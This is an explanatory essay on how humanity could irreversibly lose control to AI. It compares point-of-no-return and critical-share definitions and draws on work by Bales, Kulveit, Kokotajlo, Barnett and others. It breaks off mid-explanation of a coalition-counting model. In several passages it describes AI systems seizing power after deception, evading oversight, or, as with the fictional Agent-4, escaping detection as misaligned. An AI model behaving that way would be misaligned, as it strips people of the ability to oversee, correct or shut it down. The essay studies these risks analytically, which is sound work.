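# Irreversible loss of human control to AI: a point of no return or a critical share of control

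## What would it mean for humanity to lose control to AI for good?

Irreversible loss of human control to AI is a possible outcome of AI development in which AI systems steer civilisation instead of people, and nobody can change that afterwards. People would not necessarily die or even be poor. The subject belongs to the study of existential risk, meaning risks that would destroy humanity's long-term potential or permanently and drastically reduce it. Permanence matters most in this definition because a generation that lost its say over government and later regained it would suffer for a few decades, while a loss that nobody could undo would also deny control to everyone born later.

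Humanity's loss of control to AI could be defined as permanent once it passes a point of no return, or once people's share of power falls too low for them to recover. Both definitions require some account of what people would be losing.

### What people would lose

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the philosopher Adam Bales, separates three losses that "disempowerment" can cover. The first is domination, which is illegitimate power over people. Having power over someone means being able to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and this isn't always objectionable. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach sets the training and decides who plays where. The players consent and benefit, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. An AI system that had the same power over people, but no need to heed their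 interests, would plausibly dominate them even if it never used that power.

Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a good life, such as food, shelter, friendships and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over where civilisation goes. Bales applies this last term to humanity as a species. A human dictator who ran the world on a whim would therefore not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be deciding, although the dictator's subjects might see little difference between this and disenfranchisement.

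Disenfranchisement is the sense of disempowerment that matters most for permanent loss of control, and it is what "disempowerment" means when used without qualification. People lose the ability to influence the decisions that shape civilisation, whether or not they remain alive and well off. Bales gives an extreme example in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth live well but have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. Bales grants that some would not call this disempowerment, and leaves the question somewhat open.

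(The word also has a more everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, applies "situational disempowerment" to individual users, for instance when reliance on an assistant distorts their picture of reality. That is a different and usually more reversible trouble, though the study suggests that teams of people and AI with this problem could outcompete people working alone, and so feed the larger one.)

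AI systems can gain power without people losing it. Power over others requires someone to be subject to it, but the power to get things done can grow for everyone at once. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. People could therefore become steadily more capable while AI systems became even more capable. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether one considers what people can do or their share of total power.

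*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay rich, or get richer, while their part in decisions shrinks. Wages fall towards zero as a share of national income, but people live on dividends or state transfers, and the economy grows fast. More and more of that growth serves AI operations unconnected with anything people want. Elections continue and crime falls, while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. The paper compares humanity's cultural position in this future to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art in some ways flourishes more than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

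Absolute disempowerment is harsher. People struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop providing the resource-intensive goods that only humans need. Citizens live under laws too complex for any of them to follow, and the state comes to treat human decisions as a source of error. Kulveit and colleagues also compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison doesn't quite fit people who struggle to meet basic needs, since the cattle are fed. It suggests that the line between the two degrees of disempowerment is blurry, and that a population could lose all its influence while its basic needs were still met.

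### Seizure and drift

An AI takeover, in Bales's usage, is AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity. The usual story involves very capable systems with goals of their own, which outmanoeuvre the people in charge, often after a period of deception. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a seizure or a hostile AI, as when firms replace their staff with AI because their competitors have, and governments do the same because their rivals have. Humans can lose influence this way even if each system does exactly what its owner asked. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recounts a similar division in the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight, while in passive loss, people delegate decisions that then become too complex or opaque for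 anyone to supervise. Takeover fits the idea of a point of no return, and gradual loss fits that of a falling share of control, but only loosely. Gradual loss can also include a point of no return. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, cites a forecast by Krook of a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy that reaches a tipping point. Gradual delegation would also make a sudden seizure much easier, for example if AI systems already ran the army's supply lines.

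Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Bales considers the case for the most radical outcomes speculative. It assumes AI systems with goals that reach far into the future and require enormous resources. One version of the argument, in which AI systems take power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering, also requires systems strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that human work and human threats no longer matter to them. That version is most plausible if force serves the systems better than trade, and Bales points out that nations often find that trade serves them better than war. Kulveit and colleagues don't need these assumptions, but they do assume that AI will outcompete people in almost every role and that people will fail to coordinate against the pressure to replace them.

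Kulveit and colleagues also say that the loss could be "effectively irreversible". This is a separate claim from the claim that people would lose influence, and it needs its own support.

### Low control, poor prospects and permanent loss

Three things often get run together at this point: how much control people have now, whether they could get more back, and whether the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give each its own symbol. They write the level of effective human influence at time $t$ as $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, running from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for strong influence. The numbers show only which way is up, since the scale has no calibration. For the prospects they use a probability:

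$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

Here $F$ is a hazardous process, such as the steady transfer of public offices to AI, and $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful human influence. The small $c$ marks the opposite event and the bar means "given", so $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the chance that people keep their influence or eventually restore it if the process takes place. The third item is the event $E_{\text{agency}}$, which either happens or doesn't.

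The amount of control a society has now can differ sharply from its prospects of keeping or regaining control. An occupied country whose government has fled abroad has almost no control over its own affairs, but may recover all of it when the war ends. Another country might still make most of its own decisions, but have already lost the means to stop a process that will take that power away. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a low estimated chance of survival is not itself extinction. Similarly, they hold that neither a low $H_{\text{agency}}$ nor a low $Q_{\text{agency}}$ establishes that an irreversible loss of influence has occurred. Establishing that requires an explanation of why no realistic means of restoration remains, not just evidence that restoration would take a long time.

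$Q_{\text{agency}}$ groups futures in which people never lose their influence with futures in which they lose it and regain it. Recoverability is whether, or how probably, people could regain lost control from a given situation, so it concerns only what can happen from that situation onwards. A process could have a reassuring $Q_{\text{agency}}$ because people seldom lose their influence, even if they would have almost no chance of regaining it once they did.

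On this account, delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people. They delegate to pilots and central banks, for example, but keep the ability to change the rules or take the job back. Disempowerment begins when they lose that ability, which can happen even while they keep their formal authority.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in degrees and at different levels, and one group can have it while another has lost it in the same situation. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can stop them from achieving their goals. The total amount of control can therefore shrink, as well as shift from people to machines.

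### A moment or a share

Irreversible loss of control can be defined by a time or by a share of power. A point of no return is the time after which a stated group, with stated options, can no longer prevent a stated outcome. A control share is the fraction of some measured form of power, such as income, votes or armed force, that people rather than AI systems hold. A control-share threshold is a share below which people could not regain what they had lost.

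Suppose a country has ten ministries, and each year its cabinet hands one of them to an AI system that does the work faster and at lower cost. It starts with transport, then tax, then health. Every handover includes a clause that lets parliament take the ministry back, and voters are happy because the trains run and tax refunds arrive early. In the sixth year, the college that trains civil servants closes for lack of students. In the seventh, the cabinet hands over the interior ministry, including the police. The last officials who know how to collect taxes without the system also retire that year.

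Someone who thinks in terms of a point of no return asks, for each year, what parliament and the voters could still do. In year six they could reopen the college, call the old officials out of retirement and run a worse tax service for a while. Suppose that by the end of year seven no such plan would work, because parliament could vote to take the ministries back but would have nobody to run them and no police to enforce the vote. Then the point of no return fell during year seven, with three ministries still in human hands. The last three handovers may feel momentous at the time, but they no longer affect whether human government can come back.

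On the critical-share view, humanity loses control for good when the share it still holds is too small to win back the rest. Suppose people run all ten of a country's ministries, then lose them to AI one by one. If the critical share is four in ten, people who are down to three ministries can't recover the others, whether the decline took seven years or fifty. A country that stopped at five could stay there indefinitely without losing control for good.

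In this story the two lines fall in the same year only because of the order of the handovers. Parliament might have been helpless with eight ministries left if the cabinet had given up the police and the tax office first, and it might have recovered from a count of two if the cabinet had kept those two and the college. The count also gives the ministries of sport and defence equal weight, although defence matters far more to anyone trying to seize power.

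The example is more realistic than it was a few years ago. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out series of actions without step-by-step human instructions) within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, ministries and federal bodies will make the change in phases, and the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government had 17 AI partners for the plan by late November. This isn't disempowerment as defined above. The announcement refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making", but also to AI that will "support decisions", and the people who ordered the change can still reverse it. Running half of a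 government's operations is also very different from having half of the control over a country. Still, because the plan sets a percentage and a deadline, a citizen could reasonably ask whether either one should be a cause for worry.

What that citizen should make of the two lines depends on two questions. The first is whether there is a fact about which year is the point of no return, or which fraction is the critical share. Kulveit and colleagues list the "key thresholds or tipping points" of human influence among the problems that still need research, which leaves open whether any sharp ones exist. The second is which way of drawing the line helps people decide what to do while they can still do it.

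## What is a point of no return, and whose options does it depend on?

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people choosing careers to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the day "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce it significantly. People often plan around the date an AI system might take over, because a plan that needs ten years to work is useless if the takeover comes in eight. Kokotajlo accepts this reasoning but applies it to the loss of influence, which might come years before any AI system orders people about or monopolises violence, and years before milestones such as a doubling of world output in four years. Someone who finished a long degree between that day and a takeover would find humans still in control but could do little to change where the world was heading.

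Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says much the same about existential risks in general. One of Ord's examples is climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that people could pass a point of no return well before the damage arrives. Ord therefore prefers to focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event.

### Three worlds where it is already too late

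Kokotajlo describes three situations in which people still run the world but can no longer save it. In one, somebody has built an AI agent with superhuman general abilities. It is still confined, and nobody knows how to align it, or give it goals that are safe for people. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and they will release them unaligned because there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system could oppose those systems. The conquest might take years, but people who are worried about the danger can no longer change the outcome.

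In another situation, many weak, narrow AI systems, rather than one powerful system, work throughout the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. The people who saw this coming wish they had done more safety research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

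In the last scenario, AI isn't good at much except persuasion. Politics has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, and the factions with the most money and data get the public's attention because they have the best persuasion tools. Kokotajlo adds a version in which the community of people trying to reduce the risk has itself broken up or become worse at seeking the truth.

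### The ball and the net

*The date of AI Takeover* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk. A reader who reviewed the post there agreed that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. The reviewer considers it a fact about somebody's plans, and illustrates this by asking when it becomes too late to stop a one-kilogram ball that is falling towards the ground.

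When a falling ball can no longer be stopped depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose the only tool is a net that breaks if the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) exceeds some limit. A 1 kg ball dropped from a 45-metre roof gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second and lands after about three seconds. A net with a limit of 19.6 kg·m/s can catch it only within the first two seconds. A net with a limit of 49 kg·m/s can catch it at any point in the fall, because the ball would need five seconds to reach that momentum.

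The reviewer's practical worry is that people might reason in a circle. The last moment for catching the ball depends on the net, so it would be odd to use that moment to decide how strong a net to buy. Similarly, anyone who forecasts that it will be too late to keep control of AI by 2030 has assumed something about what people will have ready by then, such as a way to trace AI chips or a treaty that limits their use. If people have those things ready sooner than the forecaster expected, the date may move.

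The reviewer also doubted that influence over AI runs out at any identifiable moment. The reviewer suggested, partly as a joke, that people lost some of it when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Historians could date a takeover, but the date it became unavoidable would depend on what would have happened in a huge number of alternative histories, which are unlikely to all point to the same day. Kokotajlo had written that influence might fade over several years, and might already have begun to. The reviewer thought this should have been the main picture, with the single date as a rough approximation to it.

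### Whose influence, and measured from when

Kokotajlo conceded most of this in his replies but denied that it weakened his argument much. He had defined "we" as a group of people, or even one person, with some influence over the future that could shrink drastically. He had also meant to measure the loss from the influence that people hold today, so the point of no return can't lie in ancient Greece. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, he argued, the date that matters is when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". Another reader defended the post with the film *Armageddon*, in which a bomb is used to deflect an asteroid. The bomb must go off well before the impact, so a plan based on the date of the impact would be nonsensical.

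Measuring from today seems right for career advice. Someone choosing a five-year degree needs to compare what they could do now with what they could do in five years, and opportunities that Wiener missed are irrelevant to that comparison. But measuring from today doesn't give a precise date for the point of no return. If a group's influence falls by a fifth every year, the group will have lost half of it after about three years and nine-tenths after about ten. The phrase "significantly less influence" in Kokotajlo's post could describe the three-year mark, while "mostly dries up" sounds more like the ten-year mark.

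Measuring from today also means that if a group's influence keeps falling by the same fraction each year, the loss of nine-tenths of it is always about ten years away. Ten years from now, the group would have a tenth of its present influence, yet its point of no return would still be ten years off. Measuring from a fixed year would solve this, but it would be better to ask whether the group can still bring about a particular result than what fraction of its influence remains.

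A particular result can have a sharp deadline even when influence fades smoothly. The ball gains speed gradually, but for a given net there is still an exact last moment to catch it. The two halves of the reviewer's objection are therefore slightly in tension. The ball example shows that the date depends on the means of intervening, but also that the date can be quite definite once somebody specifies those means. If nobody knows how strong the net is, the chance of a successful catch falls gradually, and the deadline depends on how high a chance people require.

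### Changing the "we"

A small group can pass its own point of no return for reasons that hardly affect anyone else, such as running out of money or internal quarrels. Its failure would then be a poor guide to whether a government could still act. In a later note, Kokotajlo also separated points of no return caused by AI from those caused by other things, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. Both kinds matter to someone deciding whether to go to graduate school.

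Governments have options that no group of researchers has, and Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how long those options will last. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, supposes that major governments come to see further development of the most advanced AI as an unacceptable risk. The question is whether they could still stop it. The paper describes what stopping it would involve:

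- a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system
- monitored data centres that hold all large clusters of AI chips
- tracking of new chips from the factory onwards
- limits on research that would make the training limit easier to get around
- inspections, so that rival states can trust each other to comply.

Barnett then lists fifteen developments that could spoil this plan and grades them by how hard they would be to undo. Four are reversible, including the lobbying power of AI companies and the refusal of states to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to untraceable owners or a society's dependence on AI. Five would be almost impossible to reverse. One of these is the discovery of more efficient training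 methods, which people can't easily unlearn. Another is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, which Barnett defines to include one that could greatly help to build a more dangerous successor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it once it is trained. Its files are also easy to copy, and a government that deleted every copy could not reliably prove this to its rivals.

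For these governments, the day somebody trains such a model is therefore a strong candidate for the point of no return. If nobody trains one in the meantime, the deadline depends on how quickly the computing power needed for training falls, which researchers know only roughly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that now needs 10,000 chips would fit on a single chip of the same kind after a little more than eight years at the slow rate, or a little more than two at the fast rate. A limit on training would become unenforceable some time before then, because inspectors can't watch every chip in the world.

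The governments Barnett considers have already decided that they want restraint. Governments that still need persuading have less time, because persuading them takes some of it, and persuading them may never be possible. In the 2025 essay *AI timelines and points of no return*, Gabriel Alfour distinguishes a "hard" point of no return, after which AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a "soft" one. After the soft point, people could still turn the systems off in theory, but there would be "not enough geopolitical will left to do so", perhaps because economies and armies rely on them, or because people have fallen in love with them. Alfour thinks the soft point will quite likely come first and be about as hard to recover from.

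Readers of the essay disagreed about where this point lies. One thought the world had clearly passed it already. Another mentioned that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying users because people liked it. That shows how attachment can work, although a company changing its mind about a product is very different from states being unable to act. A harder objection was that political will comes and goes. Governments that don't care about AI risk this year might care next year and lose interest the year after, so it's hard to see how there could be a point of no return. Alfour answered that he meant something worse than indifference, a situation in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains. This answers the objection, but it makes the soft point much harder to establish, because someone would have to show both that nobody wants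 to act now and that the will to act couldn't return.

Alfour and the commenter also disagreed about what a single country could do. Alfour thinks that a G20 member could once have made a ban on superintelligent AI a priority, but that this is now hardly conceivable. The commenter could easily imagine it happening. China's leader might order a secret study, decide that superintelligence had to be stopped and threaten war to force negotiations. Or AI might wreck the labour market and bring an anti-AI party to power, although a four-year wait for an election could be too long. Both were considering the same governments in the same month, but they disagreed about whether the option still existed because they had different ideas of what a government might be willing to do.

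### Everyone at once

The largest possible "we" is all of humanity, idealised as perfectly coordinated and following the best available plan. This gives the latest date for the point of no return. If a smaller group, such as a few researchers or a government, can still prevent the outcome, then so can humanity as a whole, by letting that group act while everyone else carries on as before. A coordinated humanity would also have plans that no smaller group could carry out.

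No such rule holds between the smaller groups. Researchers might run out of useful options long before governments do, or they might still be able to persuade a government that would never have acted on its own. The argument about coordination also depends on people choosing well with what they know. If everyone agreed on a mistake, such as trusting a deceptive AI system, humanity might do worse than if people disagreed and somebody tried something else.

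None of Kokotajlo's three worlds is clearly past this last date. If everyone acted together, the rival developers would not build their unaligned systems, and the unaligned system in the box would stay there. Investors would accept lower profits while safety research caught up, and people would stop using the persuasion tools. These worlds are hopeless because their inhabitants won't agree to do this. There could be a long period, perhaps decades, when humanity could still avoid losing control but won't. During that period, people who disagree about whether it is too late may both be right, because they have different actors in mind.

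Perfect coordination removes every obstacle that comes from people disagreeing and leaves only those that come from machines and nature. This standard can also change when the point of no return falls in the story of the ten ministries. By the end of year seven, parliament had no police to enforce a vote and no officials who could collect taxes. Perfectly coordinated citizens would need much less enforcement. They could pay their taxes unasked, retired officials would come back to teach their old jobs, and only the AI-run police could stop them. If those police did nothing, the point of no return would fall later than year seven.

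Whether that standard is sensible depends on whether an inability to agree is itself a loss of control. Chin and colleagues think it is, because they take control to include the ability to set goals, and a group that can't agree on any goals has lost that ability. On this view, persuasion tools that ruined public debate would directly damage human control. The perfect-coordination version leaves out this damage because it assumes that people agree.

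### What people "could" do

Even if we assume perfect coordination, we still need to define "could". In the discussion under *The date of AI Takeover*, a commenter points out that if the word is broad enough, there is basically no point of no return, because people always could "just sit down at a computer and type in" the source code of a safe AI. Some sequence of keystrokes would produce that code, and nothing physically prevents anyone from typing it. Under this definition, it would be too late only once there were no people or no computers left.

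A smaller problem shows what has gone wrong. A lock-keeper must open a sluice before a flood arrives, but he has forgotten the four-digit code to the cabinet that holds the controls. There are 10,000 possible codes, and each takes ten seconds to try. In one sense he could still open the cabinet ten seconds before the flood, because one of the codes would work. But to be certain of opening it, he must start almost 28 hours ahead. Starting 14 hours ahead gives him an even chance, and starting just under three hours ahead gives him one chance in ten. If a colleague phones him with the code, he can start as late as ten seconds before the flood.

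Typing in a safe AI is the same problem with an enormously longer code. Someone could hit on it by luck, but it doesn't count as an option because nobody knows the code and the odds of guessing it are too low for a sensible person to rely on.

People also need to know that something is wrong before they will use an off switch. One commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* places the point of no return at the moment even the most powerful people have lost either the means to discover a system's misalignment or the power to do anything about it. The commenter applies this to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo later co-wrote. In one of its endings, that moment comes when the people in charge clear a misaligned system called Agent-4 of suspicion. If they had never caught Agent-4, the commenter would put the point of no return earlier, at the decisions that let it become misaligned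 unnoticed, such as spending too little computing power on safety checks.

### The five parts of a complete definition

A complete definition of a point of no return has to state five things:

1. the actor, meaning who is trying to prevent the outcome
2. the options open to them
3. what they know, both about the danger and about the remedy
4. the outcome they want to avoid
5. how good their chance of avoiding it has to be.

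A point of no return depends as much on the outcome people want to prevent as on who those people are, so the same people with the same tools face a different deadline for each outcome. It may be too late to stop anyone from training a dangerous AI system but still early enough to keep the system away from the power grid. Even when it is too late for that, it may still be possible to avoid extinction.

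A definition with all five parts is clumsy, but people could argue usefully about when the point of no return falls and see what would change the answer. For example, it might be the last day on which the American and Chinese governments, using chip monitoring, a joint limit on training, and what their intelligence services know at the time, would have at least a 90% chance of preventing anyone from building an AI system that can do AI research unaided. If the governments settled for a 50% chance, that day could come later.

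Recent definitions of lost control usually leave some of this out. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions from the AI literature and finds them too diverse to yield a common one. They differ, for example, on whether people could regain control. The report excludes human disempowerment from its scope because of that outcome's "uncertain nature". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two prominent definitions. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

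| Definition | Actor | Options | Knowledge | Outcome to avoid | Required chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | people working to reduce AI risk | not listed | not stated | AI takeover | must reduce the risk "significantly" |
| Alfour, soft point | states | turning AI systems off | not stated | AI that nobody is willing to turn off | not stated |
| Barnett | major governments that want restraint | training limit, chip tracking, research limits, inspections | not stated | unrestrained development of dangerous AI | restrictions must be "sufficient" |
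| Sienicki and Sienicki | humanity | "realistic mechanisms" | not stated | permanent loss of influence over civilisation | not stated |
| International AI Safety Report | anyone | any path back to control | the path must be "clear" | AI outside anyone's control | not stated |
| EU code of practice | humans | directing, modifying or shutting down a model | not stated | risks from losing that ability | must work "reliably" |

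Only Kokotajlo and Alfour set out to define a point of no return, so the gaps in the other rows aren't mistakes, but they show how much a reader has to fill in before any of these definitions would yield a date. Barnett comes closest, with a named actor and a detailed list of options. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows how widely chips could spread before the plan failed, or how to tell whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself. But that is what experts don't know today, and the governments in Barnett's scenario might know more or less when they acted.

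Sienicki and Sienicki's definition depends heavily on the word "realistic". One reader might think a worldwide strike is a realistic way to regain influence while another finds it absurd, and the definition gives them no way to settle the disagreement. The Safety Report's "clear path" is also ambiguous. If a path existed but nobody had found it yet, control would count as lost until somebody did, so the loss might not be permanent. A path might also be clear but require a degree of cooperation that nobody expects.

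None of the six definitions specifies a numerical chance of success. Perhaps nobody could defend a precise number, but even "better than even" would make the definitions more precise. In the lock-keeper example, requiring certain success rather than a one-in-ten chance moves the point of no return by 25 hours.

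## What is human control a share of, and has anyone named the critical share?

Anyone who uses a control share has to decide what it is a share of. It could be wages, property, spending, votes and public offices, armed force or important decisions. Some of these have official statistics going back decades, and others have none. Nobody appears to have published a critical value for any of them that applies to humanity as a whole.

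### Pay for work

Kulveit and colleagues give two baselines for how much the American economy depends on people. Labour receives about 60% of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year), and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. The two figures overlap because people spend the wages they earn, so adding them would not give a total human share.

*Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This figure covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share on this measure was 66.2% at the end of 1960 but has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since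 2010. It was already below 60% when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025, so the latest figure does not mean that labour has lost seven points since then.

The Commerce Department publishes a different figure, which covers only employees. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all the income that a country's production generates. This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which American workers received less than half. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from the self-employed. A plumber who runs her own business earns some of her income by working and some by owning a van and tools, and nobody can observe the split. The bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector and adds this to the labour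 share, while the Commerce Department's figure leaves them out. If half were the critical share, the bureau's figure would be above it and the Commerce Department's below it.

The income that workers have lost has gone mainly to other people. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits, which belong to shareholders, have reached a record share. The decline in workers' share also began long before AI could do much office work. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates it to 2001, after decades in which the share stayed between 60% and 65%. The labour share measures how much the economy pays people for working, which is a rough guide to how much it would suffer if they stopped. It doesn't measure whether the rest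 of the income belongs to people or to machines.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital. This would fill a gap, but the share is harder to calculate than it seems. Suppose an accountancy firm employs ten accountants at £70,000 a year each, then replaces eight of them with an AI service that costs £200,000 a year. Its wage bill falls from £700,000 to £140,000, and the AI company uses the fee to pay its engineers, suppliers and shareholders. Statisticians record every pound as some person's wage or some company's profit, so they count none of it as an AI share.

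AI's share of the firm can be measured in at least two ways. Counting the fee puts it at 20% of the firm's sales, while counting the wages of the people it replaced puts it at 56%. If competition halved the price of the service, the first figure would drop to 10% although the AI was doing the same work. An AI share based on what firms pay could therefore stay small, or shrink, while people did less and less of the work. Neither figure shows who runs the firm, because the two remaining accountants might choose every client and check every set of accounts, or they might forward whatever the system produces.

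### Property and purchases

AI systems generally can't own property, so people own nearly all of the world's capital, either directly or through companies and governments. Ownership matters because it brings the profits and, usually, the right to replace the managers. But an owner can keep that right for years without using it. A pension fund's savers own shares in hundreds of companies and let the fund's managers vote for them. If the managers hand the voting to an AI system, the savers still own the same shares, so a measure of human ownership stays at 100%.

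A high human share of ownership can also hide how few people are owners. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, note that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. They add that TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. All of this counts as human control if the only alternative is control by AI, though it might not feel like their control to most people.

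Stead and Hobbs study this second kind of concentration. They define the extreme case as AI enabling one actor or a small group to "severely disempower a majority of people", in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The power can be economic, political or military, or it can be control over what people know and believe. Their definition is the closest thing to a critical share for the division of power among people, but it doesn't include a number. It also covers rule by a small group of humans, which would not disempower humanity as a whole.

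Consumer spending gives people another kind of influence, because firms have to make what customers will pay for. It has stayed fairly close to 70% of American GDP for about two decades, while the labour share fell by several points. The two can diverge because people also spend pensions, dividends, state benefits, savings and borrowed money. A retired couple has as much influence over what a supermarket stocks as a working couple with the same budget, but less over whether their income continues, because nobody needs their work.

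The spending share can also fall while people get richer. In an economy that produces 100 units a year, consumers might buy 70. If output grows to 1,000 units, mostly through building data centres and power stations for AI, and consumers' purchases double to 140, people have twice as much as before but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 14%. The spending share would show this kind of change, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. It would miss a household letting an AI agent choose its groceries, holidays and insurance, because statisticians record those purchases as consumer spending whoever chooses them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which would help reveal such cases.

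### Offices, weapons and decisions

People cast all the votes in elections and hold nearly all public offices, so by this measure human control is close to complete. This matters because a parliament of people can dismiss its advisers, human or artificial, and can change the law that allows AI systems to act. But a headcount would be the same for a parliament that writes its own laws and one that passes whatever an AI system drafts. To tell such cases apart, Kulveit and colleagues propose looking at how complex legislation has become, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They also propose tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security services, and checking whether elections and other democratic procedures still change what governments do.

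Armed force matters most when someone refuses to obey, but it's awkward to express as a share. A country with 100,000 soldiers and 10,000 autonomous drones has an army that is 91% human by headcount, but the drones might have most of the firepower. It also matters whether the drones can fire without an order from a person, and whether anyone can ground them. An officer who could disable the whole fleet would give people more control than another 50,000 soldiers. A fairly small force can also be decisive in a capital city but useless across a continent, so the same share can give very different amounts of control.

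Of these measures, the fraction of important decisions that people make comes closest to the idea of steering civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking a version of it for business, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But it is hard to say how decisions should be counted. A bank might receive 10,000 loan applications in a month and let an AI system settle 9,990 of them. People then make 0.1% of the decisions, but if they also wrote the lending rules and can change them next month, they plausibly still control the lending. A second bank might require an employee to approve each loan but allow only ten seconds to do it. People there officially make 100% of the decisions, even though the system makes nearly all of them in practice.

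Weighting the decisions by importance would help, but someone has to choose the weights. The choice of lending rules should count for more than any single loan, but two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether it should count for as much as a hundred loans or all 10,000. At a hundred, the first bank's employees make about 1% of the weighted decisions, and at 10,000 they make about half.

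Kulveit and colleagues also suggest cultural measures, such as the share of the most widely read and watched material that AI systems produce, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI become. These don't fit naturally into a single total, because there is no set way to weigh control over films against control over fighter jets. A society could also be near 100% by one measure and near zero by another.

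### Nobody has named a number

A critical share requires both a good measure of control and a reason why recovery would fail below that share. Kulveit and colleagues don't give such a reason, and they list such thresholds among the open research questions. Their figures of 60% and 70% describe how much the economy depends on people today, and the paper doesn't present either as a critical share.

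In a model from MIT, AI agents give people good answers and so weaken their reasons to learn things for themselves. This learning builds a community's shared knowledge, which needs constant effort to maintain. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but when AI becomes very accurate, the harm to shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The tipping point depends on whether the stock of general knowledge stays above a critical level. The model has this threshold because it describes how knowledge grows and decays. The threshold is an amount of knowledge, not a share of control, so a community could fall below it while people still held every office.

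*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The levels would vary by area, and the paper gives no number for any of them. Its main contribution is a way of measuring who has the power to decide.

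### Counting the groups that can decide

Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux is a policy researcher at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. They built their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

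Consider a company board with nine members, each with one vote, that decides by simple majority. Any five members who agree can decide, so every group of five is a minimal coalition. A group of seven is decisive too, but it isn't minimal because it has two members to spare. The number of minimal coalitions is the number of ways to choose five people from nine:

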